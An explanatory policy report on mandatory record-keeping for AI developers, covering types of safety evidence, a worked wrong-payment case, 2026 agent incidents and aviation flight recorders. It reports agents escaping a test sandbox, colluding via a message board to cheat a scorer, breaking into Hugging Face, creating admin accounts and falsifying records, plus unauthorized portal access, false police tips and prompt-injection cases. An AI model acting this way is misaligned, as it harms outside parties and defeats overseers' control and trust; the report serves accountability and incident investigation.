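# Mandatory record-keeping and pre-deployment safety evidence for AI developers

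## What safety evidence is and how it gets lost

Safety evidence is any record that helps show whether an AI system is safe or why it caused harm. It includes a developer's pre-release test results, engineers' records of their design choices, the logs a system writes during use, and stored copies of the model. After an accident, investigators need these records for traceability, which is the ability to follow an event back to the system, version, input and decision that produced it. Airlines, securities firms and medical device makers have had to keep records for decades. AI companies still decide for themselves much of what they keep, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States are working out how much record-keeping to require and how soon.

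The problem is worst with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by acting through tools such as a browser or a command line. A chatbot's wrong answer stays on the screen, where the user can copy it, but an agent's wrong action may leave only its effect behind. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 23 experts from universities and industry, describes an agent incident as a trajectory, a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and memory accesses. The cause may lie at any point in that sequence, so one saved question and answer will rarely explain what went wrong.

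### Kinds of record

Often one company develops a system and another uses it in its work (EU law calls them the provider and the deployer), so the records are split between them.

| Record | Who usually holds it | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Training records: the data, feedback and methods behind a model version | Model developer | Whether the fault could have come from training |
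| Test results from before release | Model developer | Whether anyone had looked for this failure, and what they found |
| Design decisions and change logs | Each company, for its own part | What changed before the fault appeared, and who accepted the risk |
| System prompt: standing instructions that accompany every request | The company that wrote it | Which rules applied on the day |
| Activity log: a time-ordered record of what the system received, produced and did | The company running the agent, the model developer, or both | What happened, in what order, on what input |
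| Chain of thought: the text in which a model reasons before it acts or answers | Usually the model developer | Which inputs the reasoning took up, and any plan it contained |
| Stored model version, with its settings | Model developer | Whether the same input produces the same fault again |

Development records are the more familiar half of safety evidence. Many of the commenters cited in NTIA's *AI System Documentation* (2024), a page from a US Commerce Department agency's review of AI accountability, wanted developers to document design choices, training data and each version's test results. The agency agreed that companies should keep these records while a system is in development or use, and for some years afterwards. One commenter proposed three years, another at least seven.

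*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) matches each kind of record that a running system produces to the causes it can reveal. Two of its examples show that a record of changes can help investigators find a cause but doesn't always settle the question. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company traced this to an edit of the system prompt, which the conversations alone would not have revealed. A month earlier OpenAI had released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users. OpenAI had the full change history but could only hypothesize that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial individually, had caused the flattery in combination.

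Chains of thought can be very direct evidence, but they need more caution. In one evaluation, an OpenAI agent's chain of thought contained a plan to cheat by skipping the tests on its code. But Ezell and colleagues note that the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action, so an investigator should treat it as a lead and check it against the activity log.

No document from before release can replace that log. Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that only a record of the run shows what an agent did, whereas a configuration can show what it could do.

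### A wrong payment, from complaint to cause

An invented case illustrates the dependence on records. A tenant uses a budgeting app whose agent pays her bills. The app company built the agent on a model it rents from an AI developer. On 2 March the agent sends $1,840 of rent to a stranger's account. Her landlord's office is slow with its books and doesn't ask her for the missing rent until May. She complains on 12 May.

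The bank has a record of the payment's time, amount, destination and login. If the tenant and the agent share one login, nobody can tell which of them paid, and the inquiry ends with each blaming the other.

If the agent has its own login, the app's activity log shows a call to the payment tool. But if the log omits the details of the call, especially the account number, investigators cannot tell whether the agent supplied a wrong number or the payment service corrupted a correct one. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Agents* that if a rule depends on a field the log never captures, nobody can determine from the log whether the system complied, however many other events the log contains.

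Suppose the account number is there, and it is the stranger's. The app is supposed to get the tenant's approval for any new payee, and the log records that she pressed "confirm". Unless the app tied her approval to that account number, the entry proves only that someone pressed a button. Zhao works through a similar constructed case, in which an agent emails a document to an outsider after a confirmation in its chat window. A separate server issues permissions, and its complete log contains none for that email, so Zhao can conclude that the agent broke the firm's rule. For another email, the server's log was lost in a storage migration, so Zhao can't reach a verdict.

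Investigators next need to find out where the stranger's account number came from. The agent had read an email, apparently from the landlord, announcing new bank details. If the app stored the agent's outputs but not its inputs, and the tenant has since emptied her mailbox, investigators cannot tell whether a fraudster sent the number or the model made it up.

Once they have the email, they can ask why the agent acted on it. The system prompt may have included an instruction to check changed bank details with the user. But the app company has rewritten that prompt twice since March and kept no old copies, so they can't tell whether the agent ignored the instruction or never had it. The chain of thought could show whether the agent noticed the change of account at all.

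The model developer handles the last step. Investigators run the same email and prompt several times on the version that was live in March and on the version before it. The older version stops to ask the user, but the newer one makes the payment. The change log shows a February update that trained the model to interrupt people less often, and the test records show that nobody tested it on altered bank details. This explains the payment and means that every other customer using the February version runs the same risk. If the developer has retired that version without keeping a copy, nobody can run the comparison, and the app company can only guess from the forged email why the model paid.

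### How the records disappear

The most common gap may be that nobody made the record. Robert Saul leads the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers with security incidents. His slides, *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (Saul, 2025), report that customers lack logs of prompts and answers, histories of model versions and traces of agents' decisions. "If not collected before the incident, it does not exist," he writes. Amazon sells logging services, which is a reason to discount the sales pitch but hardly a reason to doubt that customers lack these records.

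Some records are missing because the developer and its customer agreed not to keep them. Under an arrangement called zero data retention, a model developer does not store a customer's prompts or the model's responses after delivering the response. Businesses that handle medical or financial data have good reason to want this. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that removing names from logs is a weak substitute, because researchers have repeatedly recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymized data.

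Other records are deleted when their retention period ends, which is the time for which a company must or chooses to keep them. OpenAI's developer documentation says that the logs it uses to detect abuse are kept for up to 30 days by default. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required 30 days of storage for business users of its most capable models, including those who previously had zero retention. The company says this is because some attacks become visible only across many requests. It then deletes the data automatically unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise, and it may keep flagged material for up to two years. Anthropic's pages differ on its other models. *API and data retention* says that conversations are not stored by default, while *How long do you store my organization's data?* describes deletion within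 30 days. Transcripts from Anthropic's hosted agent service are kept until the customer deletes them.

None of these 30-day periods would help the tenant. An ordinary rent payment is unlikely to trigger a misuse filter, so the developer would have deleted its copy by 1 April, almost six weeks before her complaint. Payment law gives her longer. Under the CFPB's Regulation E, the US rule on consumers' electronic payments, a bank must deal with a notice of error it receives within 60 days of sending the statement that first shows the error. If her bank sent that statement on 31 March, she has until 30 May, 89 days after the payment. Whether a mistake by her own agent counts as an "error" under the rule is a separate matter. The app company could keep its own logs for longer. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that even the six-month minimum in the EU AI Act may run out before anyone notices an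 attacker who corrupts an agent's memory a little at a time.

Overwriting a record is harder to notice than deleting it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) contrasts agents with ordinary computers, whose operating systems protect their logs from tampering. Most agents write to a simple file that a malicious tool can overwrite. Evidence can also be lost without tampering. An engineer who edits a system prompt in place destroys the old one, and text planted in an agent's working context may disappear after a single task.

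A model can also change or go out of service even if every log survives. Ezell and colleagues list what a faithful re-run may need, including the same model version, settings and surrounding software. With a newer model, investigators can learn how the system behaves today, which may differ greatly from how it behaved in March.

An attacker, an employee or the agent itself may also alter records deliberately. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that the independent investigation of the 2026 Hugging Face incident found attempts to spoof or alter transcripts. The usual defence is a tamper-evident record, which is stored so that any later change is detectable. Software computes a hash of each entry, a short fingerprint that changes if the entry does, and builds it into the next entry's hash, so that an edit in the middle breaks the chain. Nian and colleagues found such protection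 in only two of the approaches they surveyed, although in their own tests, checking each action and recording it this way added a median delay of just 8.3 milliseconds. Zhao stresses that an intact chain proves only that nobody changed the entries. Finding events that the agent never entered requires comparing the log with a record that the agent does not write, such as the bank's.

Finally, the evidence may survive intact but be inaccessible to outsiders. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed a malicious email to make the assistant leak confidential data. Ezell and colleagues observe that the public notices described what happened but omitted the details that would explain why the assistant complied. Public databases of AI incidents have the same gap because they rely on news reports and voluntary submissions. Companies do have legitimate reasons for secrecy, since logs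 contain personal data and trade secrets. Pustozerova and colleagues also raise the possibility that an attacker might provoke an incident to force a disclosure. They therefore separate what a company should log from what it should reveal, and to whom.

### Why the timing matters

Investigators cannot interview an AI agent months after an incident as they would a human witness. If the app company asks the model in May why it paid the stranger in March, the model generates a new answer from the input it has in May. In experiments, Nian and colleagues partly recovered who or what was responsible for an action after the ordinary logs were gone. They inferred this from the remaining traces, and they are clear that nobody can recreate evidence that no system captured.

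A developer can serve one model version to millions of users at once, so a fault recurs wherever the same conditions do, and the harm grows during the delay. Suppose the February version handles ten million payments a day and misdirects one in 100,000. In the 71 days between the tenant's payment and her complaint, it would misdirect 7,100 payments, scattered over many apps and banks, and each would look like an isolated error. Automatic monitoring will not reliably catch the pattern. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of failures in cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Someone has to compare records from many separate complaints to find that they involve the same version, and by then the earliest records may have expired.

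### Three duties, and the question of law

Laws in this field impose three duties that public debate tends to confuse. A record-keeping duty requires a company to make and store records, whether or not anything goes wrong. An incident-reporting duty requires it to tell an authority when a defined event has occurred. A pre-deployment duty requires it to show evidence of a system's safety before releasing the system or putting it to use.

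A company can do any one of record-keeping, pre-release testing and incident reporting without the others. It may log everything and tell nobody. It may also present excellent test results, win approval and then keep no logs. Sidhu and colleagues explain that this is risky because tests before release cover the failures someone anticipated, while real use produces others. The EU AI Act provides an example of reporting without record-keeping. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, its duty to report serious incidents with high-risk systems has applied since 2 August 2026. But the European Union has postponed the main requirements for those systems, including logging and technical documentation, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. In theory, a company could have to explain an incident to an authority before the Act requires it to keep the relevant logs.

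Reporting duties also apply only to events that meet a threshold. The EU definition of a serious incident mainly covers harm that has already happened, while California's "critical safety incident" includes some deceptive behaviour by a model even if no one has been injured. The tenant's lost rent would probably not meet either definition, nor would a near miss, such as a wrong payment that the bank happened to block.

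All three duties set rules for a company before anyone is harmed, and an authority can enforce them even if no harm occurs. The main legal alternative is liability after harm, under which an injured person sues and a court may order the company to pay. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company. It could lead to better or worse records, because a firm that expects lawsuits may keep careful logs for its defence, or keep few so that it has little to hand over.

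The policy question is whether the law should require AI developers to keep records, and to show evidence of safety before release, early enough for investigators to trace an incident before its harm spreads. A requirement would still leave open which developers and records it covers, how long developers must keep the records, and who may read them. Without one, companies, their customers and the courts would make those choices.

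## The OpenAI agent incident at Hugging Face and other AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to do this. Hugging Face knew within days that it had an intruder but could not identify it, and OpenAI did not know its own agents were responsible. The two companies discovered the connection on 20 July by comparing stolen credentials and other traces, which was possible only because both had kept this evidence.

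OpenAI's technical report is the fullest account of the company's side of the incident and ends with a list of events timed to the minute. Two outside research groups reviewed part of the evidence, almost all of it from the week of 7 to 13 July. The account of events before and after that week rests largely on OpenAI's word, although the company had little to gain from much of what it admits.

### Two months of early signs

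The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find a security flaw in software and write a working attack on it. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should have had no open route to the internet. It left out safeguards that its public products have, to measure the models' full ability. Most of the later trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. A smaller part came from a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards.

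The first signs appeared during training. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files it could not reach, a task OpenAI had accidentally made impossible. The agent tried to reach the internet through an internal server that supplies software packages. It failed, but it left a file on the server. Four days later another agent, also missing a file, left a note there asking for a copy. From 13 May other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the server into a message board. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet. At about the same time, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using the board and noticed internet access that the rules forbade.

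On 26 May, agents also created a repository on Hugging Face using other people's login tokens, which they had found exposed in public. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this with the July attack, but its traffic logs recorded agents writing to strangers' Hugging Face accounts more than six weeks before the break-in. OpenAI does not explain in its report what the team that noticed the message board did next.

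On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a scan of machines on its research network. The staff who responded traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to reach other machines. OpenAI therefore had a largely correct explanation two weeks before the break-in. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped, and it continued. OpenAI gives no reasons for that advice. It concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents.

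The agents then generated so much traffic that the server failed late on 4 July. This time responders found that an agent had created an administrator account for itself. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Preserving the storage was a good decision. OpenAI needed only a clean rebuild to resume its research, but wiping the disks to remove the fault could also have erased the notes from May.

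Even then, according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. Their own staff had identified it eight days earlier. The cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet again and started a new board.

More record-keeping would probably not have changed the decision of 27 June, because the people who made it already had the essential evidence. They seem to have lacked a rule about what to do with it. OpenAI has since adopted a rule for its most serious alerts, under which staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A legal duty to report near misses might have had a similar effect in June, but only if it covered agents that were on a company's internal network and had not yet harmed anyone outside the company.

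### How the two companies matched their records

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the new board. From 11 to 13 July, agents looking for the answers to the test combined exposed credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. They ran commands on 41 of the servers that process its datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Hugging Face must therefore have had fairly detailed logs.

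Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 17 July, when neither company knew that OpenAI was responsible, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. By the time OpenAI understood its own part, Hugging Face had also contacted the FBI.

Two days later, on 19 July, an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own research network led to the answer. OpenAI describes this activity as separate from the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and some of it came from a different model. A monitoring tool picked up unusual activity at 12:03 UTC, and by 17:37 responders had traced it to ExploitGym and begun to stop the runs. Without these attacks, OpenAI might have taken much longer to examine what other agents had done the week before.

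Investigators then worked backwards through earlier runs. One run had involved a file on the public storage platform of another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. Investigators used that file to identify a single account where the agents had been storing data and tools outside OpenAI. OpenAI arranged to preserve the account's files and remove them from public view. The files included Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again on 20 July, this time to warn it.

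Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to its own break-in. The shared credentials made a connection possible but didn't prove it, since many people can obtain the same stolen credential. Hugging Face then supplied stronger evidence from its investigation, which had found the network name of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account. An unrelated attacker would have had little reason to leave both traces.

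Each company had kept records that the other needed. If OpenAI had deleted the files in the outside account, it would have had no Hugging Face credentials to ask about. If Hugging Face had reset its credentials in bulk without recording which ones the intruder took, it could have mistaken OpenAI's call for another report of leaked passwords. Without the server name in Hugging Face's records, the two security teams would have had much less evidence to work with.

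OpenAI told the public about the incident on 21 July. Once investigators were looking, good records let them attribute the intrusions in about a day, but the attribution came nine days after the first intrusion and a week after the agents had taken the private code.

Containing the agents also put evidence at risk. On 20 July responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by models and shut down six workloads the models had started. OpenAI also re-imaged the machines it knew were compromised, which normally erases their disks. The company does not say how much it copied first. Much evidently survived, because its chronology gives the minute when an agent created one of the administrator accounts and the minute when responders deleted it. A preservation duty that forbade such deletions outright would have kept more evidence but left the agents with more access. Staff can avoid most of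 that conflict by copying data before deleting it, if they have the tools ready.

OpenAI estimates that its present system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI was judging its own monitor, and it already knew what to look for. If the estimate is roughly right, the agents had written enough to reveal what they were doing in time to be stopped, but nobody was reading it.

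### The review by METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI asked two research organizations to examine the agents' behaviour: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which works on the risks of AI systems that act against their developers' wishes. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes their findings. OpenAI gave the reviewers about 1,300 agent transcripts with the raw chains of thought and arranged conversations with its staff. The reviewers took no payment.

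From 7 to 13 July, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began as an offshoot of the cheating. One agent had started the board on 8 July after concluding that its task had no legitimate solution, and more than 50 others were posting within a few hours.

Network logs can show that hundreds of agents connected to Hugging Face, but not why each one did. The reviewers used the agents' chains of thought to sort their stated reasons for joining. The most common was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Other agents wanted the solution to a particular task, or credentials and infrastructure that agents could share.

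An agent's written reasoning may not match what actually drove it, but here separate evidence supports it. OpenAI found that no model had ever correctly answered 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents that talked about cheating were therefore mostly discussing tasks that no model had solved, which fits the motive in their chains of thought. An investigator needs the results of many old test runs, as well as the transcripts from July, to see this.

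Agents falsified some records of their own actions, although the reviewers did not see them alter the underlying source from which their transcripts came.

OpenAI's agreement with the reviewers limited the work to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in connection with the Hugging Face attack. It excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion reached, how good OpenAI's own investigation was and whether its planned repairs would help. OpenAI also defined the period under review. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their task.

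As a result, the best independent evidence is about the agents, and there is much less about the company. A regulator would want to know why staff who had seen the message board on 27 June let the test continue, but the review period began ten days after that date. It also ended before the activity of 19 July that finally led OpenAI to Hugging Face. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but describes it as one of the experts retained to assist OpenAI's lawyers. CrowdStrike's work is therefore a weaker check than an investigation by people who don't report to OpenAI.

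Meanwhile, OpenAI had shut down the workloads that used the main model's family by 23 July and locked away the models' weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model, keeping copies in restricted storage. This was a sensible way to contain a system that had just attacked another company. But an outsider who wanted to test whether the model would do the same thing again in a similar situation would have needed OpenAI to switch it back on. Greenblatt describes an analysis of transcripts and conversations with staff, with no new runs of the model.

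### What a root-cause investigation needs

A root-cause analysis examines the conditions that produced the immediate error. In late July, before the review appeared, METR proposed that AI companies systematically log such incidents and investigate the worst in depth. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead those investigations or at least review them closely.

METR divides the questions for investigators into two groups. The first covers the misbehaviour itself: which models took part, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether they colluded or tried to deceive people, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. The second covers its origin: whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause.

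To answer them, METR says outsiders need to be able to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations;
- read complete transcripts, or have the environments they need to reconstruct the incident;
- interview staff;
- search the training data with automated classifiers, for example to count how often similar incidents occurred during training.

METR adds ablation tests for the most thorough investigations. Researchers remove part of the training data and check whether the resulting model still misbehaves. If it doesn't, the removed data probably contributed to the misbehavior.

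The Hugging Face review met some of these conditions. The reviewers had transcripts with chains of thought for the week of the attack, and could talk to staff. But OpenAI searched the training records itself. It went back through millions of past transcripts and found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure had both become more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one training task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program broke into the place where the program was stored, copied the answer and received a reward, which reinforced the behavior.

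This is a plausible root cause, and a much more useful finding than "the agents escaped", because it suggests that other models from similar training may behave the same way. Outsiders have also had less chance to check it than any other part of the account. The reviewers worked almost entirely on data from 7 to 13 July, but the training in which agents first used a message board had begun in May or earlier. OpenAI searched its own records seriously and published results that reflect badly on its training, but another team might have identified different causes.

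Even with perfect logs of the July runs, nobody could test what caused the incident if OpenAI had discarded the training data, the reward records and the model. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so developers need to keep the evidence for at least that long after an incident is discovered. METR suggests that narrower first investigations could establish the basic facts sooner.

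Deep access is risky for developers because training data and model weights are among their most valuable secrets. Outsiders who run a dangerous model also need a secure place to do it. And there are too many incidents to investigate them all this way. By May 2026, METR had already published a report on 44 in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR proposes logging everything and reserving deep investigations for the most serious events. Its views on access aren't entirely disinterested, since it would be an obvious candidate to carry out those investigations, but it is hard to see how anyone could trace a fault to training without most of the items on its list.

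OpenAI hasn't disclosed some basic facts about the Hugging Face incident, including the names of the main model and Organization 1. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in an earlier update that agents also compromised credentials on four other platforms. Of the other companies whose customers' accounts or systems the agents used, the technical report names only Modal, a cloud computing service. Security may justify leaving a company unnamed, but it less clearly justifies withholding the reasoning behind the decision of 27 June.

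### Incidents that developers found months later

Hugging Face knew that somebody had broken in, but in several other incidents of 2026, nobody recognized what had happened until the AI developer searched its old transcripts, often months later.

One of these involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent was internal and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

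OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of what the company called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September, in an email to an address that the agency keeps for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later and took until 15 September to confirm that the flaw existed. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

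OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials, and offered supporting evidence. That offer depended on the June transcripts still existing in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for both the unauthorized access and its response.

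Anthropic's cases were smaller, but some took even longer to find. On the night of 18 July, its Claude Haiku 4.5 model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. According to the police department's chronology in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The website had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached the homicide investigators, but the department still called the delay unacceptable.

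Anthropic could explain how this happened because it knew the model's task and instructions. The model was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. Its instructions told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. The police had the text of the tip and the time it arrived, and could hardly have told from those alone whether the cause was a badly drafted instruction or a malicious prank.

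Anthropic's agents also filled in applications for US visas. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports one application in May and 19 in August, all for temporary visits or stays. The government had processed none of them when they were discovered. Anthropic disclosed the applications on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which groups them with other cases of models submitting sensitive forms on real websites. The company says the cases had minimal real-world impact, and that it notified every government agency involved and briefed the White House. It did not name the agencies, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026), named the State Department.

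The longest delay concerns an incident in January. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models gained access to real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found these cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while preparing material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

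| Incident | Event | Developer found it | Affected party told | Event to discovery | Discovery to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in (OpenAI) | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 9 days | Same day |
| Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days |
| False police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 72 days | 9 days |
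| Visa applications (Anthropic) | One in May, 19 in August | By 9 October | By 9 October | Up to 161 days for the first | Unclear |
| Access to an outside organization's system (Anthropic) | January | August | By 9 September | Six to eight months | Up to 39 days |

The two delays have different causes. The time before discovery depends on whether the developer still has the transcripts and whether anyone searches them. In the Medicare, Philadelphia and January cases, the records were more than a month old when somebody recognized the problem, so a developer that deleted everything after 30 days would no longer have had them. But the records had been available to search all along. Anthropic later showed that a large search is feasible. It ran a simple filter for signs of internet access over some 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that remained. The search found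 the same four break-ins and no others as serious.

Even a search on that scale may miss kinds of misconduct it wasn't designed to find. Anthropic published its result on 9 September and discovered the Philadelphia tip 19 days later. The two findings don't contradict each other, because the company considers the form submissions much less severe than the break-ins. But the later discovery is a reason to keep the transcripts even after the first search finds nothing.

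How soon a developer reports an incident after discovering it depends largely on the developer's choices and organization. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for at least four weeks before it wrote to Services Australia, but it contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the credentials. In the Hugging Face case, the credentials were still a danger as far as OpenAI knew, and a well-known company had already announced a break-in. A developer faces no such pressure when the affected agency has noticed nothing. The Australian government is now preparing AI safety legislation for 2027. The route OpenAI's email took suggests that a reporting duty would also require the government to assign someone to read the reports.

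The visa forms are the closest example of harm that spread while nobody traced it. A model submitted one application in May, and models submitted 19 more in August. If the same kind of test produced all 20, a developer that had promptly reviewed the May transcript could have changed the instructions before August. The actual damage seems to have been slight, but a repeated fault like this would matter much more if the forms moved money or changed medical records.

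Outsiders have had little success in getting the underlying evidence. Greg Casar, a US congressman, wrote to Anthropic on 10 August to ask for the logs from the cybersecurity incidents. In a second letter, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not released them and said it had not addressed his question about how often, over the past year, its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorized environment. Anthropic was preparing transcripts for METR in the same month. A company can have good reasons to trust a specialist research group with material that it won't give to a politician, who might publish it, but at present the company decides who sees it.

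All five incidents in the table happened during the developers' own training, testing or internal use. A pre-deployment duty might not have applied to any of them in time, and the main model in the Hugging Face attack was never going to be released. Whether the state laws on frontier developers required a report depends on how each law defines an incident.

The table also includes only incidents that developers looked for, found and disclosed. OpenAI and Anthropic appear in it partly because they searched enormous numbers of old transcripts and published what they found. A developer that kept no transcripts, or never searched them, would have no incidents of this kind to report. As long as searching is voluntary, companies that search thoroughly will tend to look worst in public.

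## Flight recorders in aviation

Airlines cannot choose whether investigators will have records to examine after an accident, while AI developers still largely can. Since 1958 the United States has required crash-protected recorders on high-flying airliners, and an agency that neither operates nor regulates aircraft investigates the crashes. This system is an obvious model for compulsory AI records and for the proposed US review board for AI incidents, but it took decades to get right. Investigators have repeatedly recovered recorders in good condition that had never captured the information they needed or had already erased it.

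### What the recorders capture and how they survive

The flight data recorder stores measurements, known as parameters, such as altitude, airspeed, heading and engine thrust. The cockpit voice recorder stores the pilots' conversation, their radio calls and any other sounds an overhead microphone picks up. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) describes how investigators use the background noise to work out engine speed or when a stall warning sounded. Roughly, the measurements show what the aircraft did, and the voices help explain why the crew acted as they did. Both devices record in a loop, replacing the oldest material with new.

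*Aviation Recorder Overview* (Grossi, 2006) describes the tests that a flight recorder must pass. Grossi was a recorder specialist at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents. The recorder's memory must survive an impact of 3,400 times the acceleration of gravity, a flame of 1,100°C for 30 minutes, 30 days in sea water and the pressure at a depth of 20,000 feet. It must also survive ten hours in an oven at 260°C. Regulators added the oven test because magnetic tape recorders that had passed the short flame test proved vulnerable to long fires after real crashes.

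The first standard, in the late 1950s, required flight recorders to withstand only 100 g. Manufacturers mounted most early recorders near the cockpit or in a wheel well, where impact and fire often ruined them. In the 1960s the FAA raised the figure to 1,000 g and moved the recorders to the tail. An earlier US rule had required them to be as far back as practicable, but the government had withdrawn it.

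A recorder also needs electricity. Swissair flight 111 caught fire and crashed off Nova Scotia in 1998, killing 229 people, and both of its recorders stopped nearly six minutes before impact. Sometimes the best evidence comes from a device that wasn't designed for investigations. Fire destroyed the flight data tape of a Lauda Air Boeing 767 that crashed in Thailand in 1991, but engineers recovered fault messages from the memory of its engine controls. Grossi recounts that these messages gave investigators specific information about the thrust reverser that had deployed in flight.

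### How the duty came about

The first US rule, issued in 1941, required aircraft to record their altitude and whether the radio transmitter was on, according to Australian Aviation's *The Role of Flight Recorders*. It followed a series of airline crashes. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then wrote the safety rules, repealed it in 1944 after wartime shortages made the equipment unobtainable.

The Civil Aeronautics Board tried again in September 1947. In *Flight Recorders for Scheduled Air Carrier Operations* (1947), it announced that recorders "are now available" and required them to log altitude and vertical acceleration. Six months later it exempted aircraft under 10,000 pounds, explaining in *Flight Recorders for Scheduled Air Carrier Operations* (1948) that small aircraft could not protect the device in a severe crash, that the extra weight burdened them more, and that a recorder would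 add little to investigations of their short, low flights. It withdrew the whole rule later that year because, Grossi writes, no suitable recorder existed after all.

Nine years of study followed. The rule that lasted, adopted in August 1957, required airliners over 12,500 pounds that flew above 25,000 feet to record altitude, airspeed, heading and vertical acceleration against time. The recorders of the period scratched these readings onto metal foil that moved six inches an hour, so a whole accident might occupy a tenth of an inch, which investigators read through a microscope. Grossi concludes that the early devices could at best establish what had happened, with much less certainty about why.

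Australia became the first country to make cockpit voice recording compulsory after a crash. David Warren, a scientist at a government laboratory in Melbourne, had built a prototype in the 1950s that recorded voices as well as instrument readings, but aviation authorities showed little interest. In June 1960 an airliner crashed into the sea near Mackay, Queensland, killing all 29 people on board. The inquiry could not establish the cause and recommended that aircraft carry recorders.

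| Step | Main requirement | Before or after accidents |
|---|---|---|
| US, 1941 and 1947 | Two measurements | After crashes in the early 1940s; both rules withdrawn |
| US, 1957 | Four measurements against time | After the same crashes, but timed by the arrival of a workable recorder |
| Australia, 1960s | Recorders, including cockpit voice | After the Mackay crash |
| US, 1966 to 1967 | 30 minutes of cockpit voice | After accident investigators asked for it |
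| US, 1972 | Many more parameters, for newer aircraft types only | Before the 737 rudder accidents, but the rule exempted the 737 |
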